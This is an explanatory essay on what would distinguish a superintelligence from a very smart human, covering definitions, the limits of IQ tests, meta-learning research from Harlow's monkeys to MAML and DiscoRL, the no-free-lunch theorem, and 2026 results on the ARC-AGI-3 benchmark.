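# What distinguishes a superintelligence from a very smart human: learning to learn, choosing what to find out, and checking its own decisions

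## What is a superintelligence, and what does a test score leave out?

A superintelligence is a system that far surpasses the best humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. The word usually refers to artificial intelligence, although the definition doesn't require a machine. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and by 2026 AI systems were solving research-level mathematics, so one more win over people is little evidence of superintelligence. It is hard to say what else a system would need, but much of the answer lies in three abilities that ordinary tests barely measure: improving how it learns, choosing what to investigate, and judging whether it was right.

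In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave an early and much-quoted definition of such a machine as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess on what principles. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) kept the comparison with individual people, defining a superintelligence as a general intelligence far ahead of the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning.

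A system could meet both definitions and still fall short of a large company or a whole research field, since organisations do things that no single member could. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, therefore uses a stricter definition. It places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually everything people do. For example, a superintelligence would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because the experts could otherwise build a superintelligence and give it the problem. AlphaGo, DeepMind's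 Go-playing program, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain. Even a system that did qualify would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, since physics and the theory of computation limit any mind.

Bostrom's later book, also called *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, only faster.
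- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on work that splits into parallel parts.
- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, though how far quality comes apart from speed and numbers is open to argument.

### What an intelligence test measures

The usual measure of human cleverness is the IQ test, a set of short problems in areas such as vocabulary, arithmetic and patterns of shapes. The score shows how a person compares with others of the same age, with 100 as the average. More than a century ago, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this shared element the general factor, or *g*. The pattern is strong, and Stanovich and West (2014) note in *What intelligence tests miss*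 that few cognitive processes turn out to be independent of *g*. But *g* is a pattern in test scores, and Sternberg (2021), in *Meta-Intelligence*, calls it a statistical regularity and leaves open whether any single thing in the mind corresponds to it.

A typical test item, which Sternberg uses as an example, asks for the next number in the series 8, 10, 7, 9, 6. The rule is to alternately add two and subtract three, so the answer is 8. An examiner has already chosen the question, put everything needed to answer it on the page, and prepared an answer key. A high score is good evidence that a person can answer well-posed questions, but much weaker evidence of what the person would do without an examiner. A mind working beyond the edge of human knowledge would have no examiner.

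Such a mind would have to learn how to learn. Researchers call this meta-learning, which means using many tasks to learn a method that makes new tasks quicker to learn. Someone taking up a fourth musical instrument knows to practise the hard bars slowly and separately, and gets further in a month than they did with their first instrument.

A superintelligence would also have to choose what to find out. A driver whose car won't start tries the headlights before taking the engine apart, because checking the lights takes seconds and can point to a flat battery.

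A superintelligence would also need self-validation, which means checking its own answers, decisions and methods. For example, a shopkeeper adds up the day's takings from top to bottom and then from bottom to top, because she is unlikely to make the same mistake both ways.

Ordinary tests measure these abilities slightly. A candidate who rereads their answers will catch a few errors, and a vocabulary score partly reflects how well someone learned words in the past. But a single score combines these effects with everything else the test measures, and an hour is too short for differences in learning to show.

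### What psychologists find missing

Stanovich and West argue that IQ tests leave out part of thinking, whereas other critics usually complain that they leave out empathy, motivation or social skill. They define rationality as acting to reach one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence, and they note that no common IQ test measures either. The omission probably matters, because intelligent people are not reliably rational. Performance on tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning has a correlation with intelligence of only about 0.20 to 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring those figures shows that between 4 and 12% of the variation in performance is shared with intelligence. The tendency to weigh evidence in favour of one's own side is almost unrelated to intelligence. Much of this work used university students, whose scores are close together, which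 shrinks any correlation. Stanovich and West say that even after correcting for this, a person's intelligence and rationality can still differ considerably.

In their best-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is 5 pence, but many people say 10 pence, which would make the bat £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The psychologist Shane Frederick found in 2005 that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong. They could easily do the arithmetic, but they had an answer that felt right and didn't take the few seconds needed to check it.

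Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia", which Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* defines as failing to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. According to Orbiter's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak proposed 20 subtests for a "rationality quotient" in a 2016 book. Such tests need questions and an agreed standard for good answers, so they can show whether someone bothers to check an answer but less about whether that person could check one that nobody else knows.

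Sternberg lists the steps involved in solving a problem: recognising that it exists, defining it, representing it in the mind, allocating time and effort, forming a strategy, monitoring progress and evaluating the result. On a test, examiners have done almost all of the first two steps for the candidate. A car company with a model that isn't selling has to do them itself, working out whether the fault lies in the engineering, the design, the marketing or the sales force before anyone can fix it. Sternberg calls the understanding, control and coordination of such higher processes meta-intelligence. The idea helps identify the work that examiners do for candidates, but it has much less data behind it than the work on rationality. Sternberg admits that the construct still needs validating, and only imagines what a test of it might look like.

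### How people build and test AI systems

Most leading AI systems are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation piece by piece. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training means adjusting those numbers. In the main first stage, the model predicts the next piece of existing text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation a little more probable. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An agent is a system that acts, observes the result and decides what to do next. A language model can serve as an agent when developers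 connect it to tools, such as a web browser, and let it run for many steps.

An AI model's weights normally don't change after training. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that many current systems learn only during training or from their input, and argue that a robust system would continue to learn and retain new skills.

Reinforcement learning is much like an exam, since somebody has to supply the task and the marking. This is true even of the most general measure of intelligence available, the Legg–Hutter score, on which Genewein and colleagues base their scale. It is a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. The agent has to learn these tasks as it goes, so good learning and good exploration raise the score, but the reward still comes from outside the agent.

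Developers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it contains 43 exceptionally hard problems that can each take a specialist several hours to several days. The model receives a question, a tool for running Python code and a fixed limit on how much text it can use to think. It then submits a short program that returns the answer, and scores one point if the answer is correct and zero otherwise.

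Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that the best result on the original version was 38%, by GPT-5.4 Pro. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% on the revised version, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but the revised one leaves little room for improvement. LLM Reference, a tracker site, lists a 100% score from the end of that month in *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Astra also scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to find its way through unfamiliar environments, was 99.9%.

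Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions, has remained difficult for AI models for longer. In September OpenAI listed scores of 57.2% for Astra with tools and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

The standard reasoning benchmark used text-only questions that were easy to mark and took an expert a few hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares this format obsolete and recommends giving up at least one of its features. Test-makers could add images, set much longer tasks, accept work that is hard to grade, or pose problems that no human can solve. Epoch has tried the last option with a benchmark, described in its *AI in math*, of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. The benchmark has no answer key because nobody had the answers, but it still required most of an examiner's work. A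 mathematician, Thomas Bloom, picked the problems, and each one is written in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Examiners also make mistakes. When Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it had to deal with errors in 42% of the problems.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose testing a wider range of abilities. Their framework names ten: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and steering one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would give private tests of every ability to each AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what share of those adults the system beats. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) say good tests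 are scarcest for five of the abilities: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

The framework has a place for all three of the abilities an exam misses, but it covers them unevenly. Metacognition includes noticing one's own errors, judging how likely one is to be right, and selecting a strategy for learning. Choosing what to investigate gets less attention. The nearest entry is "knowledge discovery", a sub-heading of problem solving, which concerns generating hypotheses, experiments and solutions for scientific questions rather than deciding which questions deserve the effort. The framework also compares systems with a sample of ordinary adults, so it could show that a system had outperformed nearly all of them, but not by how much.

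The neglect is a little odd given the origins of the term AGI. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, separately, to Shane Legg, who suggested it in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. The goal described in that book was systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding that could learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created.

### Probability and expected value

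Choosing what to find out and checking an answer both depend on handling uncertainty, which relies mostly on two ideas from probability. One is updating, which means revising a belief by the right amount when evidence arrives. Stanovich and West illustrate it with a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects the virus, but it also comes back positive for 5% of people who don't have it. If someone picked at random tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus?

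The most common answer is 95%. The correct one is about 2%. Among 1,000 people, one has the virus and tests positive, while about 50 of the other 999 test positive by mistake, so a positive result points to a real infection in roughly 1 case out of 51. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(hypothesis given evidence) = P(evidence given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The prior is the probability before the evidence, here 1 in 1,000. The probability after one test becomes the prior for the next, so if a second test with independent errors also comes back positive, the probability rises from about 2% to about 29%. No evidence can change a prior of exactly zero. According to Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that new data could in principle change it.

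The other idea is expected value, which turns beliefs into decisions. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that treatment gains 100 points for a patient who has the virus and loses 5 points through side effects for one who does not. After a single positive test, treating has an expected value of about 0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 5, or roughly −3, so the doctor should hold off. After two positive tests it is about +25, so the doctor should treat. The second test is useful because its result can change the decision. Reinforcement learning also uses expected value, since it adjusts a system's weights to raise the expected reward.

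## How does a system learn how to learn?

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow showed that monkeys can learn how to learn. He gave rhesus monkeys a long series of small puzzles. In each one, a monkey saw two objects, such as a cube and a cylinder, and could move one of them. Food was always under the same object, whether that object was on the left or the right. After a set number of trials, Harlow switched to a new pair of objects, using 344 pairs in all.

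The first trial with a new pair is a guess, so practice can't raise accuracy on it above 50%. Learning shows on the second trial, when a monkey that found food should choose the same object again and one that found nothing should switch. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems, barely better than chance. In the last 112 problems, they were right more than 90% of the time. The objects were new in each problem, so the monkeys weren't carrying over answers. Harlow credited them with "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem".

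Monkeys in these experiments usually practised moving objects for food beforehand, so they weren't just getting used to the equipment. Part of the improvement came from dropping bad habits. Early on, the monkeys kept returning to a favourite object, or left one that had just had food under it, apparently to see what was under the other. The skill also carried over to a different task. *Going back to “basics”* (Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) describes how Harlow next gave the same animals problems in which the food moved to the other object partway through. The monkeys did consistently better on these than in the first experiment, even though the problems look harder.

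Variety seems to matter more than the amount of practice. Medin describes an experiment by Arthur Riopelle in which monkeys had 2,000 trials on only six problems, then learned new problems about as well as monkeys with no training. In a later experiment, monkeys that saw ten new problems a day later did better than monkeys that saw three new ones and seven repeats. A little variety may be enough, though, since another group did very well after working through every pairing of just four objects. Medin also doubted that the monkeys had grasped an abstract rule, and thought expectations of reward spreading from one problem to the next could explain the results.

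### Two loops

Harlow's monkeys learned which object had the food in each problem and, more slowly, got better at learning this across problems. *Structure learning in action* calls the fast kind of learning parametric learning and the slow kind structure learning. AI researchers usually speak of an inner loop, which learns one task, and an outer loop, which changes how the inner loop learns.

In a machine, the outer loop gives the system a task to attempt, then adjusts the system so that it learns better next time. Whole tasks take the place of the single examples used in ordinary training. A meta-learner should therefore be tested on tasks that were not in its training and scored on how well it does after a little experience of each. Researchers have built the two loops in several ways, which differ mainly in what the outer loop can change.

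### Learning a good starting point

A neural network learns by gradient descent. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. It normally begins from random weights and can take a great many steps.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, left gradient descent as it was and learned the place to start. Their method, MAML, looks for weights from which one or a few steps will be enough for a new task. The inner loop takes a step on task *i*:

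θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the starting weights, Lᵢ for the loss on the task, ∇ for the gradient and α for the size of the step. The result, θ′ᵢ, is a copy of the network adapted to that task. The outer loop then changes the starting weights themselves:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

The sum runs over a batch of tasks, and β is another step size. The losses in the outer equation are measured on fresh examples, using the adapted copies, so MAML doesn't optimize how well the starting weights perform before any learning.

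A small invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, θ, and there are two tasks. The loss on task A is θ², so the best value is 0. The loss on task B is 4(θ − 10)², so the best value is 10, and the same error produces four times as much loss as on A. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at θ = 8, where the total loss is 80. MAML with a step size of 0.1 settles at θ = 2, where the total loss is 260. It stays near A's best value because A is slower to learn, while B's slope is steep enough that a single step on B takes θ from 2 to 8.4. After one step on each task separately, the total loss is 12.8 from MAML's starting point and 41.6 from the ordinary one.

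Finn and colleagues first tried the method on sine waves. Each task was a wave with a different height and horizontal shift, and the network had to predict the whole curve from a few points. After MAML training, five points were enough for a good fit. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, the network could still continue the wave into the other half, so it had learned that these curves repeat. Ordinary training on the same waves worked badly. The same input has a different correct output in each task, so the network learned nothing useful to build on.

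Given one labelled example of each of five new image categories, MAML classified 48.7% of everyday photographs correctly. An ordinary pretrained network adjusted on the same examples reached 28.9%, and guessing would give 20%. Simulated robots trained with MAML learned to run at a new speed or in a new direction within a few updates, while ordinary pretraining sometimes did worse than a random start.

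### A memory that learns

MAML still relies on gradient descent, a procedure that people designed. In 2016, two teams used the outer loop to find the learning procedure itself. Yan Duan and colleagues called their version RL², and Jane Wang and colleagues described theirs in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both used a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries its memory forward in a set of numbers called the hidden state.

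At each step the network receives its latest observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. It updates its hidden state, which serves as its memory, and chooses the next action. The memory lasts through a whole series of attempts at one task, and the researchers reset it when a new task begins. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the series.

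Suppose every task is a pair of slot machines, one of which pays out more often. The network isn't told which one, and the answer changes from task to task, so the weights can store a procedure for finding the better machine but not the answer itself. The procedure might be to try both machines for a while, keep a rough count in memory and then settle on the better one. After the researchers freeze the weights, the network keeps learning about new machines through its memory alone. *Learning to reinforcement learn* describes this as a second reinforcement-learning procedure that runs inside the network and is faster than the one that trained it.

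*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) reports that recurrent networks come close to the best known algorithms on simple problems, but leaves more complex tasks for future work. A recurrent network can in principle hold any procedure that fits in its memory, but that procedure isn't guaranteed to work on an unfamiliar task. MAML instead uses gradient descent, which is slower but can usually make further progress with more data.

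Something similar may happen in brains. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a 2018 proposal by Wang and colleagues that the prefrontal cortex works like one of these networks. In 2023, Hattori and colleagues studied mice on a task in which the rewarded choice kept reversing. Improvement from one session to the next depended on changes to synapses in one part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on ongoing activity in the same region.

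### What the memory contains

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses Bayes' theorem to explain how a network can learn while its weights stay fixed. Its simplest example is a predictor of coin tosses.

Before each training sequence, a program picks a new coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The predictor receives the tosses so far and gives a probability that the next one will be heads. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. On average, this penalty is lowest when the stated probability matches the real frequency.

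Now take a million of these sequences. About 250,000 begin with three heads, and most of those come from coins that favour heads. About 200,000 of them continue with a fourth head. After three heads in three tosses, the answer with the lowest penalty is therefore 200,000 / 250,000, or 0.8. The same reasoning for any history gives a simple formula:

P(next toss is heads) = (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

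Bayes' theorem gives exactly this answer if every bias is equally likely beforehand. The predictor never has to apply the theorem, because the frequencies in the training data already reflect it. Few of the training sequences that start with three heads come from coins that favour tails.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small network, with 20 memory cells, on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. The states of its memory formed almost the same pattern as the formula's table of counts. A head followed by a tail left the memory in about the same state as a tail followed by a head, since only the total numbers of heads and tails matter.

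A different set of training coins would have produced a different learner. Suppose half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Each coin then always lands the same way, so the predictor should be certain after one toss. Now suppose instead that 99% of the coins are fair and 1% have two heads, which is closer to everyday life. The table shows the best prediction in each case.

| Heads so far, with no tails | Coins of every bias | Two-headed and two-tailed coins | 99% fair, 1% two-headed |
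|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

All three predictors start from nearly the same prediction and see the same tosses, but they learn at very different speeds because training has given each a different prior. The third hardly reacts to three heads, because a fair coin produces three in a row one time in eight, but after ten heads it is more confident than the first.

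The network matches Bayes' theorem only if it can represent the best answer, training finds that answer, and new tasks come from the same mixture as the old ones. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) extends the result to agents. Under the same conditions, a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning approximates the best policy for an agent that starts with that prior, including the right amount of exploration. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, and their behaviour on sequences longer than any in training is hard to predict.

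### Language models as meta-learners

Language models learn from their input, though nobody set out to make them do so, and the coin predictor suggests why. A language model also predicts the next item in a sequence, and each document it trains on is a little like a new coin. The document has a language, subject, author and format that the model isn't given. A model that infers these from the first paragraph will predict the rest better, so ordinary training favours models that can do this.

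Suppose a model is asked to continue the text "Paris, France; Cairo, Egypt; Lima,". Almost anything could follow "Paris", but after two pairs the text is by far most likely to be a list of capitals and their countries, so the model writes "Peru". Researchers call this in-context learning, and it happens without any change to the model's weights. On the Bayesian account, the examples in the text play the same role as the tosses, and the prior comes from the mixture of documents in the training data. If the list paired capitals with the wrong countries, the model should need more examples before it followed the pattern, because few documents look like that.

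In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proved that, for artificial text in which a hidden topic governs each document, a good enough next-word predictor will infer the topic shared by the examples in its input. The proof shows how in-context learning could arise, but real text is much messier, so it may arise differently in practice.

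Evidence also suggests that the simplest version of this account is incomplete. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fit straight-line relationships from examples. Networks trained on only a few relationships made predictions like a Bayesian who believes that no others exist, and they did badly on new ones. With enough variety in training, the networks could handle relationships they had never seen. A strict Bayesian who considered only the training relationships possible could not have done this, so the networks had in effect learned a broader prior than their training data, much as Riopelle's monkeys needed varied problems before they learned anything general.

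In-context learning lasts only as long as the input, so it differs from continual learning, which would have to persist after the input is gone. How well current models do either, compared with people, has to be measured.

### Learning rules that machines discover

Reinforcement learning depends on an update rule, which turns experience into changes to an agent's weights. Researchers have traditionally written these rules by hand. Oh, Hessel and colleagues wrote in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) that it was still an open question whether a machine could find replacements for the basic ideas behind them. Five years later, the same line of work at Google DeepMind produced a rule that could compete with the best human designs.

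*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a method in which the learning rule is a neural network called the meta-network. The meta-network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces targets for the agent to move towards. It starts with random weights, so its targets are not useful at first. Many agents then play a variety of games, all learning from the same meta-network. An outer loop estimates how well the agents perform after their updates and adjusts the meta-network so that the next updates will help more. When this process ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

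The agents also make some predictions that have no meaning at the start. With a traditional rule, an agent predicts something definite, such as its future reward. In DiscoRL, the use of these predictions is learned in the outer loop. When Oh and colleagues examined them afterwards, they found information about upcoming large rewards and about how varied the agent's choices would soon be.

The first version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari video games and also worked on two collections of games outside its training set. The researchers added those collections to make Disco103, then tested both rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules beat or matched the leading hand-written ones on several benchmarks, and that training on more games, and more varied ones, made the rule stronger. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that Disco103 took 2,048 specialised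 processor cores running for 60 hours.

In later tests, Gaspard used Disco103 to train small agents on six tasks and compared it with DQN, a well-known hand-written algorithm from the previous decade. DQN scored higher on four of them. The agents were much smaller than those used to produce Disco103, trained for less time and read numbers from the game's memory instead of images. Still, a rule that was better at learning in general would probably have done well despite these differences.

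Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found a different problem with the comparison. Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN came largely from how long each system kept outdated data, rather than from a more adaptable rule. Luo reversed the controls partway through a simple game called Catch and measured how quickly agents recovered. Both methods also train on a store of past experience. When the stores differed in size, Disco103 led DQN by 0.52 on this measure, but with stores of equal size it trailed by 0.09. When Luo emptied the store at the moment of the change, Disco103 trailed by 0.32.

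The same audit shows that Disco103 does more than apply a fixed formula. The rule has its own memory, which builds up over an agent's lifetime. With this memory working, agents learned Catch well even when the rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than normal. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, they no longer learned well with the smaller rewards.

Another method is to have language models propose changes to a learning algorithm as ordinary code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparison between the available methods. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), language models evolved new versions of a standard algorithm called SAC. The median improvement over the original was about 40% on 17 simulated control tasks. The score rose from 302 to 647 on a running task, but by only 1.4% on another.

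In all of this work, people still run the outer loop. Harlow chose the objects, Finn and colleagues chose the sine waves, and the DiscoRL team chose 103 games that come with a score. The system finds its own way to learn, but people decide what it should become good at learning. The outer loop can also give the system goals that nobody intended.

### Why there is no best learner

People continue the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5 because they expect simple patterns, and that expectation comes from outside the data. Ortega and colleagues point out that 29 is also a possible next term. The formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 29 for t = 1 to 5.

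David Wolpert proved a formal version of this point in 1996, known as the "no free lunch" theorem, and he and William Macready extended it to search problems the following year. If all possible worlds count equally, every learner has the same average error on cases it hasn't seen, so a sophisticated algorithm does no better than random guessing.

Four coin tosses are enough to see why. There are 16 possible sequences, and only two begin with three heads. One continues with a head and the other with a tail. If all 16 are equally likely, then predicting either heads or tails is right half the time, however clever the reasoning behind it. Treating every sequence as equally likely is a much stronger assumption than it sounds, because it means that the past carries no information about the future. The predictor that treated every *bias* as equally likely could learn, and after three heads it gave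 heads a probability of 0.8.

So the theorem rules out a learner that is best in every conceivable world, and adding more loops doesn't get around this. A meta-learner improves because new tasks resemble old ones. If every possible sequence of tasks counted equally, experience with old tasks would not help with new ones. Harlow's monkeys did well because he kept the food under the same object from one trial to the next. If he had started moving it to the other object after every trial, the practised monkeys would have got the second trial wrong nearly every time, while a beginner would have got it right about half the time.

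The theorem is compatible with general intelligence, though people sometimes take it to mean otherwise. It also allows a superintelligence to have strengths without equal weaknesses in our world, because the weaknesses can lie in worlds that never occur. Our world isn't a random draw from all conceivable ones. Objects persist, causes have regular effects, and the same few physical laws hold everywhere. A learner whose assumptions fit these facts can outperform another on every task that anyone will ever set.

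A system that starts with broad assumptions also loses surprisingly little predictive accuracy, and Ortega and colleagues give a limit on the loss. Suppose a Bayesian predictor considers many hypotheses and gives the true one a prior of 1 in 1,000. However long the sequence, its total penalty will exceed that of a predictor that knew the truth from the start by at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. That is the penalty for ten blind guesses between two options. With a prior of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits.

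The extreme case is a prior over every possible computer program, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Each extra binary digit in a program halves its prior probability, so simpler patterns start out more probable, but no computable pattern has a probability of zero. The theoretical agent AIXI uses this prior, but no machine can calculate it exactly. The Legg–Hutter score relies on the same preference for simplicity.

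The practical danger is that the world may differ from the training tasks in a way the prior doesn't allow for. In a mild example, Gaspard trained a learning rule on 16 games generated by random neural networks. The rule came close to DQN on those games. On all six human-designed tasks, it did better than an untrained rule but worse than DQN. In one of those tasks, Acrobot, an agent has to swing a jointed arm back and forth to build momentum before it can reach the goal. The generated games were short and gave a reward at every step, so they may have offered little practice at working toward a delayed reward. Gaspard notes that too little training could also explain the gap.

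The predictor trained only on two-headed and two-tailed coins is a worse case. If it is given a fair coin and the first toss is a head, it predicts with certainty that the second will be too, and half the time it is wrong. Bayes' theorem then can't produce a new prediction, because every hypothesis has a probability of zero, and a real network would output whatever its weights happened to give. Nothing inside the predictor could have signalled the failure in advance, since it was most confident just before it failed.

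Reserving 1% of the predictor's prior for coins of every other bias would have fixed this. After one head, the predictor would give the next head a probability of 0.997 instead of 1, which is almost as accurate if the coin does have two heads. If the next toss is a tail, it would rule out the trick coins, return to 0.5 and start learning about the new coin at the normal speed. A mind working beyond human knowledge would often meet things unlike anything in its training, so it would need to allow for the unexpected in how it learns as well as in what it believes.

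## Do today's AI systems learn new things as well as people do?

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Two pianists may play a piece equally well, one after ten lessons and the other after ten years, and a listener can't tell from the performance alone which of them learns faster. AI developers can likewise get a high score on a fixed task by using enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore wanted tests to use tasks that a system hadn't prepared for, and to give credit for learning them from little experience.

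ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, builds such tests. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is about learning, whereas the median-human level that Genewein and colleagues used is about performance.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the latest of these tests, a collection of 135 small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough for the player to work out the basic idea, and later levels combine it with new ideas.

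The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games, so knowledge of particular games shouldn't help. Players can still rely on a few general expectations about how the world works, such as that objects persist, that they may fall or bounce, and that some of them pursue goals.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time:

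level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people typically need 10 actions and an AI system takes 20, the system scores 25% for that level. ARC Prize stops the attempt at five times the typical human number of actions, where the score would be 4%. Later levels count for more, and a system gets only a little extra credit for using fewer actions than people. Only moves in the game count as actions, no matter how much reasoning the model does before each one.

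ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public to set the human figures. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its report that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The human figure for each level is the median among people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

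### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.5%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 replays to explain the low scores. The models often noticed what a single action did without working out how it fitted into the game. They also mistook new games for ones in their training data, as when GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout.

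In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions without learning how the game worked. It thought clicking teleported the character, a mistake that happened not to matter on that level. The second level depended on pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. With reasoning preserved and thinking effort at the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model works out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than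 people even after they could finish the games.

Other developers caught up within weeks. The table's scores up to 20 November come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The later scores are for the standard set-up only and come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
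| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

### Why memory makes such a difference

In the standard set-up, the model thinks privately before each move, then writes a reply and makes the move. The software then discards the private thinking and carries over only the reply, so the model chooses its next move without its earlier reasoning. When the conversation gets too long, the software also deletes the oldest messages. The other set-up keeps the private reasoning and condenses old material instead of deleting it. Developers call this condensing compaction.

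OpenAI tried both changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The 13.3% starting score is higher than 7.8% because it comes from the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

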